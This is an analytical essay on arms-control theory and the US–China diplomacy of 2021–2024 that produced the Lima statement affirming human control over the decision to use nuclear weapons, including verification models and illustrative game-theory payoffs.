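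Schelling worried most about what he called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Even if neither side wants war, either may strike first because it believes the other is about to. The Soviet plan to attack on hearing a NATO release order is an example. Anything that makes either side less likely to form this belief by mistake benefits both.

A shared interest is not enough to produce an agreement. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. One obstacle is that both sides would gain from a deal, but each wants the best possible terms. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, traces this idea to Schelling. States can argue over every number in a missile limit, but a one-sentence principle leaves them little to bargain over.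 The other obstacle is the fear that the rival will cheat.

### What an inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could prove it isn't cheating on an arms agreement by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. They argue that rivals refuse such inspections, and so seldom limit their arms, because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. A workable deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without endangering the inspected state, and for many weapons no level of inspection does both.

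In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. If the watching state relies only on its own satellites and spies, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret arms programme costs k, succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and brings a gain of G if it succeeds. The state gives the next period a weight of δ. The left-hand side is the reward that a cheat risks losing. S is what the deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. Better satellites raise τ and make a deal easier, while a weapon that a state could build quickly and that would transform the balance of power makes one harder.

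If satellites and spies are not enough, the state can admit inspectors, which also raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. In practice, inspectors also learn things that would help the watching state in a war. If they learn enough, that state would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the bargain. The other state foresees this and keeps the inspectors out.

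Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build in open shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while nobody abroad knew. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded him, so inspecting it would have helped the Americans who were trying to overthrow him. Negotiators reached the INF Treaty of 1987 after replacing "anytime anywhere" inspections with a narrower scheme, which included a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

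The Iraqi case depends on a contested reading of Saddam's motives. The usual explanation is that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Captured recordings support Coe and Vaynman's reading, since in them Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security.

Nuclear command is an extreme case of the same problem. To verify that a person decides on a launch, inspectors would have to study the software, communication links and procedures that carry an order from the leader to the crews. Anyone who understood these would also know how to interrupt them. Better sensors may not help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and AI can produce information that is useful for spying as well as for proving compliance. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, rivals could agree on human control of launches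 only if each expected the other to comply with hardly any checking.

### Doubt as an opening

This reasoning explains which agreements are possible, but not when governments seek them. Vaynman argues in her book that agreements become more likely when a political change inside one state makes its rival less sure what that state will do next. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest can have this effect even if nobody can tell whether the change is for the better.

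On 10 September 1987, Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel to settle how much verification the INF Treaty should require. The advisers disagreed about whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's difficulties, including the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The treaty was ready for signature by December.

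The kind of agreement that follows depends on what each side previously expected of the other. Rivals who had expected each other to cheat may now risk a deal, but only with intrusive inspections, as in the 1987 INF Treaty. States that had relied on an informal understanding may write it down and add light reporting, so that they would notice if the other side changed course.

The Lima statement looks more like a hedge. Neither government had much reason to think the other wanted machines to launch its missiles, but progress in AI made it less safe to rule this out. Vaynman's account fits the statement only loosely, however. She studies written agreements with explicit rules, and the Lima sentence requires no reporting. Biden's party had lost the presidential election eleven days earlier, which is the kind of upheaval she has in mind, but worry about AI in nuclear command did not begin with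 that election.

### An example with invented payoffs

A small game helps explain why rivals might agree on the launch decision but not on other uses of computers. In the table, 4 is the best outcome for a state and 1 is the worst. The numbers are invented, so only conclusions that hold under reasonable changes to them deserve weight. In the first two columns of numbers, "restraint" means keeping humans in charge of the launch decision. In the last, it means forgoing faster decision-support software.

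| This state | Its rival | Launch decision, if human control always pays | Launch decision, if human control pays only when mutual | Faster decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Automates | Restraint | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Automates | Automates | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Restraint | Automates | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that a state is always better off keeping humans in control. A leader who automates the launch decision gives up power over the most important order a government can issue, and risks destroying the country through a software fault. If the rival keeps humans in charge, doing the same scores 4 and automating scores 3. If the rival automates, the scores are 2 and 1. The state keeps humans in charge whatever it believes about the rival, so an agreement cannot change that choice. It can only convey information, which may still be useful because a government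 that worries less about a rival's machines may keep fewer of its own forces on alert.

Human control might instead benefit a state only if its rival keeps it too. An automated rival might strike so quickly that it destroyed a human-run force before anyone had made a decision. In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, the state's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to the rival keeping humans in charge. Keeping humans yields 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and automating yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so the state should keep humans in charge if p is above one half. At 70% confidence the scores are 3.1 for keeping humans and 2.7 for automating, but at 40% they are 2.2 and 2.4. Two governments that would both prefer human control could therefore end up automating out of mutual suspicion.

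A believable promise could prevent that outcome by raising p. But a state planning to automate would also want its rival to keep humans in charge, since it would then score 3 instead of 2. It therefore has a motive to make the same promise and break it. This makes a promise alone weak evidence. It is more convincing when backed by acts that would be hard to fake or reverse, such as published doctrine or the way a state trains its officers. The threshold of one half also depends heavily on the scores. If being the only side with humans in charge scored −5 instead of 1, a state would need to be at least seven-eighths sure that its rival would keep humans in charge too.

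Decision support has different payoffs. If only one state has faster software for sorting warnings and drawing up options, it gains minutes in a crisis, so automating alone scores 4. If both have it, neither gains an advantage and both depend on hurried software, so each scores 2, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by automating whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Baker expects states that lack effective monitoring to face either this game or an assurance game with little trust.

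States can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly and can catch cheats. Suppose both restrain themselves until one detects the other cheating, after which both automate for good. A state that cheats gains 1 point in the current round. If it is caught, it loses 1 point in every later round, because it then scores 2 instead of 3. If d is the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one, those later losses add up to d/(1 − d). Restraint holds if this loss, multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least the 1 point gained, so the chance of detection per round must be at least (1 − d)/d.

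At d = 0.9, the required chance of detection is about 11% per round. If a round lasts a year, a cheat would go undetected for about nine years on average. This requirement seems surprisingly lenient because the gain from cheating is small. If automating alone scored 6 instead of 4, the required chance would triple to 33%. The requirement also depends on patience. With the original score of 4 and d = 0.5, only certain detection is enough. A government that expects a war next year has little reason to value the years after it.

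### Why the software stays outside

The calculations suggest that agreement on the launch decision needs little or no ability to detect cheating, provided each side thinks the other prefers to keep humans in charge. Agreement on the surrounding software needs a steady chance of detecting cheating, and that chance is probably very low because a program that sorts radar tracks may differ from one that recommends a strike by only a few files on the same computers.

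Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian ship. In the 1920s governments could not limit air forces, partly because factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to making bombers. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, might have made it possible to verify limits on mechanised forces, but at an enormous economic cost. A ban on advanced computing would have the same drawback. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, find cooperation hardest where military technology is hard to distinguish from civilian technology and is part of many other things that states value, both of which are true of decision-support software.

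It is also doubtful that military planners want mutual restraint on such software. STRATCOM openly intends to use AI to speed up human decisions. If its planners believe that faster software makes mistakes less likely, they would prefer mutual automation to mutual restraint, and there would be no bargain to strike. The game in the table may therefore overstate the common interest in limiting software.

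A limit might also hurt one side more than the other. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states use arms control to seek advantage as well as disarmament and stability, and he finds all three purposes in Nixon's negotiation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Whichever country thought it was ahead in military AI would see limits on decision support as helping the other. A promise to keep a person in charge of the launch decision gives neither side much advantage.

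Rival states rarely set limits on a technology before either of them has it. Canfil (2019) attributes this partly to secrecy in *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper he revised in 2026. A state that is ahead hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but its rivals hide theirs too, so it cannot tell how close behind they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Early limits therefore appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that expects to lose its lead soon. Canfil tests this argument on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems and a collection of early agreements since 1850. Perry World House lists states' desire to stay flexible while adopting a new technology as an obstacle to agreement, citing another of Canfil's articles, *The Opacity Trap* (2026).

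Perry World House thinks people often overstate such obstacles. Armed forces absorb new software slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that will take years, not months, to settle. Companies also develop much of AI in the open, and negotiators could refer to published testing standards without revealing a secret programme. This is a fair answer to the claim that any agreement would be out of date when signed, but it does less to solve the detection problem, because negotiators cannot use a public standard to check what runs on a classified network.

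The Lima sentence avoids much of this difficulty by naming no technology. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) argues that trying to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new inventions. The argument also applies to political commitments, though they are not law. The phrase "human control" would cover both a circuit wired to blast sensors and a large language model, while a list of forbidden programs would need constant revision.

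### Secrecy, voters and armies

Opposed political systems make inspections harder to accept. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country where a free press covers the armed forces and civilian companies run the relevant sites with one where the government conceals much of its business and the army helps keep it in power. In the second country, inspectors might discover corruption, military weakness or dissent among officers, as well as any hidden weapons.

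China is much closer to the second description. Its army serves the Communist Party, so inspectors who traced a launch order would learn how the party controls its generals. The United States publishes a good deal about its procedures, so China can check some American claims by reading, while the United States has to rely mainly on intelligence to check Chinese claims. The Soviet Union had a similar advantage, and Coe and Vaynman found that this led the Americans to press for inspections and the Soviets to resist them.

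China's ruling party may also favour a promise of human control over nuclear launches because it wants to protect its own power. Lonergan notes that China considers the security risks of AI from the standpoint of the regime and the party as well as international security. A party that insists on commanding the army has an obvious reason to avoid software that could act without orders. That reason does not depend on sharing American values or on good relations with Washington.

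In a democracy, an agreement may also need the consent of a legislature. An American treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) models the concessions a president makes to get it. In the model, the president knows whether the rival can be trusted, but most senators do not. A dovish president might want to cut arms even if the rival were going to cheat, so such a president's signature is poor evidence that a treaty is safe. A hawkish senator who knows the details can reassure the others in exchange for a concession, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. The other senators can believe the endorsement even if they know about the concession, provided the endorser is hawkish enough.

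Obama won ratification of New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Carter nearly secured SALT II in exchange for higher defence spending, but a series of crises made the concessions he needed to make too great. Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble with the other two treaties that Kreps and colleagues compare. Four treaties are a small sample, but they help explain the appeal of promises that are not treaties. Biden could make the Lima statement without a Senate vote, though his successor could also abandon it without one.

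Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that hawks object to treaties because the rival will not accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them, so the underlying problem is still what inspections reveal. Both accounts imply that both militaries would reject strict inspections for an agreement on the launch decision, and that a treaty without them would be hard to get through the Senate.

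Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that hawks in a democracy are best placed to improve relations with an enemy, because voters assume that a hawk would not compromise without good reason. An autocrat does not need to persuade voters, and the powerful insiders who might remove him are usually well informed already. Doves therefore have the advantage among autocrats, because they are more eager to deal. Goldfien finds this pattern with Reagan and Gorbachev, and with Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. But both cases pair a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, so they cannot show how other pairings would have done. His theory also concerns a general improvement in relations. The Lima statement required much less than that from either leader, which may be why it was possible without an autocratic dove like Gorbachev.

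Changes of government have two opposite effects on agreements. In Vaynman's account, they create the doubt that makes rivals willing to try an agreement. They also make an agreement less likely to last. Suppose that in the decision-support game there is a 25% chance each year that a new government will drop the deal whatever the rival has done. The effective value of d falls from 0.9 to 0.675, and the required chance of detection rises from 11% to about 48%. The launch decision is unaffected where human control is always the better choice, because the state's choice never depended on the deal lasting.

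### China's arms control tradition

These theories rest largely on American and Soviet experience. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025) argues that China learned different lessons as the weaker party. Its leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to draw China into a partial test ban that would have hindered its programme. When China signed a full test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Chinese officials concluded that the superpowers make rules for others once they have finished their own work.

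Under the resulting tradition, China puts building a retaliatory force ahead of reassuring rivals, and it values secrecy. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, China also insists that governments should not separate nuclear issues from their wider relationship. These habits go against what helped the American-Soviet launch notices last.

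The Lima sentence contains nothing that this tradition resists. It does not cap China's arsenal or open any site to inspection, and it applies equally to both countries. It also matches Beijing's existing position that military AI in general "must remain under human control at all times", a phrase from its 2025 white paper as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*.

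Wu wants China to place more value on reducing shared risks, but he thinks its strategists are unlikely to do so until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. By the estimates he cites, China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, while American missile defences and weapons aimed at Chinese silos kept its strategists worried. If he is right, the build-up that alarms Washington could make it easier for Beijing to keep humans in control of launch decisions. A leader who is confident that enough missiles would survive has less need for a system that launches them automatically before they are destroyed.

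Wu puts much of the burden on Washington, which he asks to accept that China can retaliate and to restrain its own weapons. A sceptic could reply that China has more than doubled its arsenal and still has not accepted a standing agreement with the United States on launch notices. Wu can answer that China's 600 warheads are still far fewer than the American total, so his explanation has not had a fair test. It is hard to know how large the Chinese force would have to be for a fair test.

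### Promises that cost nothing

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would arm if no deal prevented it. They set aside the case of a state that would not arm anyway as "uninteresting", because it needs no deal. The promise to keep humans in charge of the launch decision may be such a case, in which states give up something they did not want. According to Perry World House, governments have found the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow". Vaynman also describes a school of thought that holds that arms control merely reflects what powerful states already want to do.

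The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, makes a harsher case, drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book on the subject was subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. It ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Its argument and the theorists' models both suggest that rivals will mainly reach agreements about things they can do without. The institute and the theorists disagree over whether such agreements are worth having.

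Viktor Surikov said that he and two of his superiors backed an automatic launch system for Perimeter, so the claim that nobody wants one is too strong. A government that does not want to automate today could come to want to if it lost confidence in its submarines, or if a rival's missiles became much faster. It would then benefit from human control only if its rival also kept humans in control, so its beliefs about the rival would start to matter.

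A promise that requires leaders to give up nothing when they make it can still be useful later. It gives an official who opposes an automatic trigger something to cite, and it makes a change of policy more embarrassing. If Canfil is right that states usually turn to limits after a technology has appeared, states that wait until the promise requires a sacrifice may never agree to it.

But the reply works only if the rival believes the promise when it matters, and a promise that required no sacrifice is easy to doubt. Human control could also continue for decades because each government wants it, which would make the Lima statement look successful even though it had changed nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy also warns that Washington tends to protect agreements long after its opponents have stopped observing them. Doing so with an agreement on launch decisions would cause less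 damage than with a missile treaty, since neither country has given up a weapon in exchange for the other's promise.

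## How Washington and Beijing reached the Lima statement, 2021–2024

In December 2021 Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a position paper on military AI to a conference in Geneva. The conference was reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The paper was China's first on the subject, according to the China Daily article *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021).

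The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) stated that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It did not define the relevant systems or mention nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were outside the conference's subject, so the omission does not prove that Beijing meant to exclude them. But the paper left China free to choose whether to apply the principle to its nuclear forces.

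China also asked major countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase that reappeared almost unchanged in the Lima statement. It objected to "overstretching the notion of national security", a common Chinese complaint about American limits on technology exports. Chinese officials raised it at every later meeting on AI described here.

### The Western pledges of 2022

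In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. In July the three Western governments, without Russia and China, submitted a longer list of nuclear commitments to the conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises all five countries as nuclear-weapon states.

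France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in that working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on using nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy and proposed that the conference endorse it along with eight other measures. Britain had made its own pledge in its defence AI strategy in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

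The United States repeated the commitment on its own that October in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), which promises "in all cases" to keep a human "in the loop". The promise closes a passage on accidental and unauthorised launches, after assurances about backup sensors, safeguards and time for the president to think. The passage does not mention AI. The Pentagon presented human involvement as one more protection against a mistaken launch, much as Harold Brown had in 1980.

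Both texts cover the steps before and after a launch decision, and both use the verb "will". Washington later asked China and Russia to match these commitments, but the Lima sentence was weaker on both points.

The allies' paper was also awkward for Beijing to endorse. In its opening paragraph, the allies condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" and its "reckless nuclear actions". China could have adopted the principle in a document of its own, but anyone comparing the texts would have seen that it was accepting a Western formula presented alongside a condemnation of its closest major partner.

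### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Before the meeting, there were rumours of a deal to ban AI from various weapons, including nuclear warheads (The Washington Times, 2024), but the presidents agreed only that experts from the two governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

American and Chinese officials also met separately on arms control that month. The Americans proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and steps to avoid dangerous incidents in space. In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a Senate committee that China had given no "substantive response" and had declined a second meeting. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, noted that talks on AI went ahead anyway. Beijing was evidently more willing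 to discuss a new technology in general terms than its missiles.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

In April 2024, the two foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, agreed to hold the AI talks that their presidents had promised. On 2 May, twelve days before the talks, State Department official Paul Dean used an online briefing to publicly urge China and Russia to declare, as the United States and others had, that only humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons (Torode, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*, 2024). He called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" and said a statement by all five permanent members of the Security Council would be "very welcome" (NV, *U.S. insists on human control of nuclear weapons*, 2024).

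The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. They brought officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

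Neither government's published list of participants includes its defence ministry or armed forces. The delegations seemed better suited to arguing about chips and AI models than to settling anything about nuclear command. The legal scholar Karman Lucero, writing in Project Syndicate, took the choice of Chhabra and Center as a sign that Washington wanted to discuss concrete risks that a government can manage directly. Most of the Chinese agencies supervise technology or the economy at home, so their work had more to do with American export controls than with nuclear forces.

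Washington had set narrow limits in advance. A senior official told reporters that the talks would involve no joint research and that American policies for protecting technology were "not up for negotiation", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Officials planned to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and wanted to tell China directly that its use of AI in military and security work worried them. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reports that an official declined to comment when asked how likely a pledge on nuclear decisions was, and repeated that nobody expected a major deal.

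Beijing had different aims. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI and to present itself as a responsible power. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, translated by Geopolitechs, China also wants the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI. A UN process would give Washington and its allies less control over the rules than one they had started themselves.

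Both accounts of the meeting call it constructive, but they differ over who was at fault. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure", in a translation quoted in Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). Neither account mentions nuclear weapons. The meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement. A month later, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) described this outcome as expected.

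The talks produced no agreement, partly because neither side had come to make a deal and Washington had ruled out the concession that Beijing most wanted. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), an analysis from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, also warned that the two governments could not separate AI from the rest of their relationship, and that export controls would affect any later round. It nevertheless proposed human control of nuclear weapons as the subject for that round. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that strict human control was "a low bar to clear for agreement on military AI" (Keaten 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). However, China's military had made no pledge like the American one of 2022.

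### Refusals, summer and autumn 2024

That summer the White House disclosed that China had refused to make the commitment. Chhabra repeated at a conference that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and said every country should sign up to that principle. In September about 60 governments adopted a non-binding document on military AI at a summit in Seoul. China attended but did not adopt it. Experts said in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) that Beijing had signalled general support for human control of powerful weapons but had avoided a direct statement about nuclear ones.

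The Seoul document included a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, which is very nearly the language of the Western paper of 2022. China declined this broad pledge in September, when it was part of a longer document with dozens of other signatories and wording drafted by China's rivals. The promise it accepted in November was narrower and made only with the United States. Reporters in Lima asked whether Beijing had changed its position, but the difference between the two texts may partly explain its decision.

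### What the two governments published in Lima

Biden and Xi met for about 90 minutes on 16 November 2024 at Xi's hotel in Lima, during a summit of Pacific economies. The two governments issued no joint document. The Lima statement consists of matching sentences in their separate readouts, or summaries of the meeting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two readouts. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped on the ministry's website about three and a half hours before a spokesman's overview, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

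| Subject | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesman's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of AI systems", improve safety and cooperate | Leaders affirmed the need to cooperate and "promote AI for good for all"; nothing on risk or safety | Leaders affirmed the need to "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" and cooperate |
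| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | Leaders "stressed" the same need | Leaders "affirmed" the same need |
| Military AI | Leaders stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Leaders stressed the need to "seriously consider potential risks" and adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

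The official English texts use the same phrase about nuclear weapons, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The verb before it varies between "affirmed" and "stressed", but this probably means nothing, since China used both in the same morning. Identical wording on a sensitive subject is a sign that officials had agreed on it beforehand, and the reporters who questioned the Americans that day assumed they had.

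The sentence does not mention AI. Readers have understood it as a promise about AI because the surrounding sentences in all three texts are about AI. Read literally, it would also rule out the kind of circuit that Surikov designed for the Soviet Union.

The differences in the other two rows are larger. The main Chinese readout does not mention that Xi discussed the risks of AI or its use by armed forces in general. The readout runs to well over a thousand words, so it had room for this material, and Beijing could not have disliked the phrase "prudent and responsible", which came from its own 2021 paper. Chinese officials may have wanted to give less prominence to a sentence that covers all military use of AI, or they may have been careless. The overview restored the missing material the same day, so China is on record as having accepted it.

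The origins of the two military sentences suggest a bargain, since the one on nuclear weapons grew out of an American request and the one on military AI closely follows a Chinese text from 2021. China's sentence went on to ask countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", but the Lima statement omits that request. The US government openly wanted to stay ahead in AI and could not easily have agreed to it.

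### What Sullivan said the sentence was for

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters after the meeting. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that", and added that he was not suggesting anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds" on almost anything to do with either technology (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

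On this account, the main purpose was to show that the two governments could agree on something, and it helped that the principle was obvious. "You need to start somewhere", Sullivan said. He distinguished arms control, which concerns the number and location of a country's weapons, from nuclear risk reduction, which covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He considered the statement risk reduction and called it a foundation, but he declined to predict further steps, which he said would be up to China.

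The governments may have given up something they did not want, which would fit his explanation, and still found the sentence hard to agree on. In a January 2026 op-ed in Mint, an Indian newspaper, titled *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, Sullivan wrote that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation". If so, the bargaining had begun by the time of the Woodside meeting and continued through the Geneva talks and the refusals of 2024. He conceded that the result might sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", but said there was no such thing in dealings with the Chinese government on weighty security matters.

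He gave two reasons. The first was that Chinese officials are "inherently skeptical" of American proposals for reducing risk. The second was that talks with Washington on AI and nuclear weapons would "open daylight" between Moscow and Beijing, because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Two days after the Geneva talks, Xi and Putin had agreed in Beijing to deepen their partnership, which Xi might have been reluctant to disturb.

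Sullivan had an interest in making the negotiation sound hard, since he was partly responsible for it and was using the op-ed to argue for more such talks. His account of Chinese suspicion is still believable because it matches what others recorded at the time. The Pentagon complained in 2022 of "little progress" with China on strategic dialogue "despite consistent U.S. efforts", and Jenkins described the unanswered proposals two years later. His point about Russia has less support. It is an American's reading of Chinese motives, and a two-country statement that placed no demands on Moscow cannot have done much damage to Beijing's relations with it. A vote at the United Nations would have been a more public break with Moscow.

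### Why Beijing moved

Sullivan refused to explain why China had changed its mind. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today", he said, and left reporters "to fill in the gaps". The Chinese readouts contain no explanation either. Outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from its policies and the timing, and several explanations are plausible.

China's policy of never being the first to use nuclear weapons, known as no first use, is consistent with a promise of human control but does not explain why China agreed to one when it did. A country that intends to fire only after a nuclear attack has less need to hurry, provided that some of its missiles survive, so it gives up little by leaving the decision to people. But China has had this policy since 1964. It reaffirmed the policy in May 2024 while ignoring the American proposals, and it declined to promise human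 control in Seoul that September.

The dispute over no first use may have delayed the Lima statement. China had proposed a no-first-use agreement, which Jenkins told senators that American agencies would have to study. The United States had considered such a policy in its 2022 review and found the risk "unacceptable" because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. From Beijing's perspective, Washington was asking for a small promise that suited it while rejecting a larger one that China had been making for decades. China might well have withheld its agreement for this reason, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

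Others might explain the agreement by its timing. Biden had two months left in office, and this was his last meeting with Xi as president, so Lima was Beijing's last chance to settle anything with his team. A concession to a departing government is also less likely to lead to demanding follow-up, because the officials who would press for the next step are about to leave. The main Chinese readout included a reference to ensuring "a smooth transition", and Xi said he was ready to work with the new administration, so the sentence may have been a small sign of goodwill to both administrations.

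If China wanted something in return for its agreement, it would normally have waited for Donald Trump, the president-elect, who would be in office for four years. Biden's team could offer almost nothing by then, and Sullivan said that Biden carried no messages between Xi and Trump. The long negotiation also counts against the idea that the election result produced the statement. The end of Biden's term probably served as a deadline, but that helps explain why the statement came when it did more than why China agreed to it.

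Refusing may also have become embarrassing. By the autumn of 2024 three nuclear-weapon states had made the promise, about 60 governments had backed a version of it, and American officials kept telling the press that China would not. A refusal was also hard to defend because China's own 2021 paper called for relevant weapons to be under human control, and it is hard to think of a weapon more relevant than a nuclear one. Zhao's remark that Beijing wants to look like a responsible power supports this explanation, although he was speaking about why China took part in AI talks at all.

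The way China published the sentence, however, suggests that it did not agree mainly for its image, since a government with that motive would be expected to advertise the agreement. Beijing put the sentence near the end of a long readout, and its foreign ministry gave Reuters no immediate comment, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported. The American side announced the statement as a first. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never made this statement before.

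Chinese officials may also have been genuinely worried about AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) found Chinese experts concerned that it could weaken nuclear deterrence, speed up escalation and lead to nuclear use or misuse. In its 2021 paper, China asked countries to prevent "the deepening of strategic miscalculation", which Lonergan treats as official recognition of the same danger. This is good evidence that people in China take the problem seriously, but weaker evidence about why the government agreed in Lima. The experts do not run the government, and SIPRI also points out that China is pursuing much the same military AI as the United States. Worry about AI would also have been a reason to sign in Seoul, which China did not do.

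China's no-first-use policy, concern about AI and the damage to China's reputation were all factors in September. By November, Beijing was considering a narrower sentence that it could agree with Washington as an equal, without joining a document written by others, and its American counterpart was about to leave office. These changes seem the most likely explanation for the timing, while the older factors explain why China could accept such a sentence. Drafts from the negotiation would help test this. If they showed that Washington had spent most of the year asking for "all actions critical to informing and executing" and then settled for "the decision", the Americans would have compromised at least as much as the Chinese.

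### What the statement lacks

Sullivan told reporters that the White House would describe the sentence as an agreement. In the readout's more cautious wording, the leaders "affirmed the need" to maintain human control, whereas the three Western governments had written in 2022 that they "will" maintain it. A lawyer could argue that affirming a need is not a promise to meet it, although that would be a weak defense for a government found to have automated its launch orders.

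The statement is a political commitment. Neither leader signed a text, no legislature voted on one, and nothing in the readouts suggests an intention to create legal duties. Asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry the statement forward, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not," but he expected some of the Biden administration's work with China to continue "in the natural course of things".

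The readouts do not define "human control", "the decision" or "use". They do not provide for information exchange, inspections or a complaints procedure like the one the American and Soviet navies set up in 1972. They name no officials to follow up and set no date for a second round of AI talks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt wrote that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to anything more.

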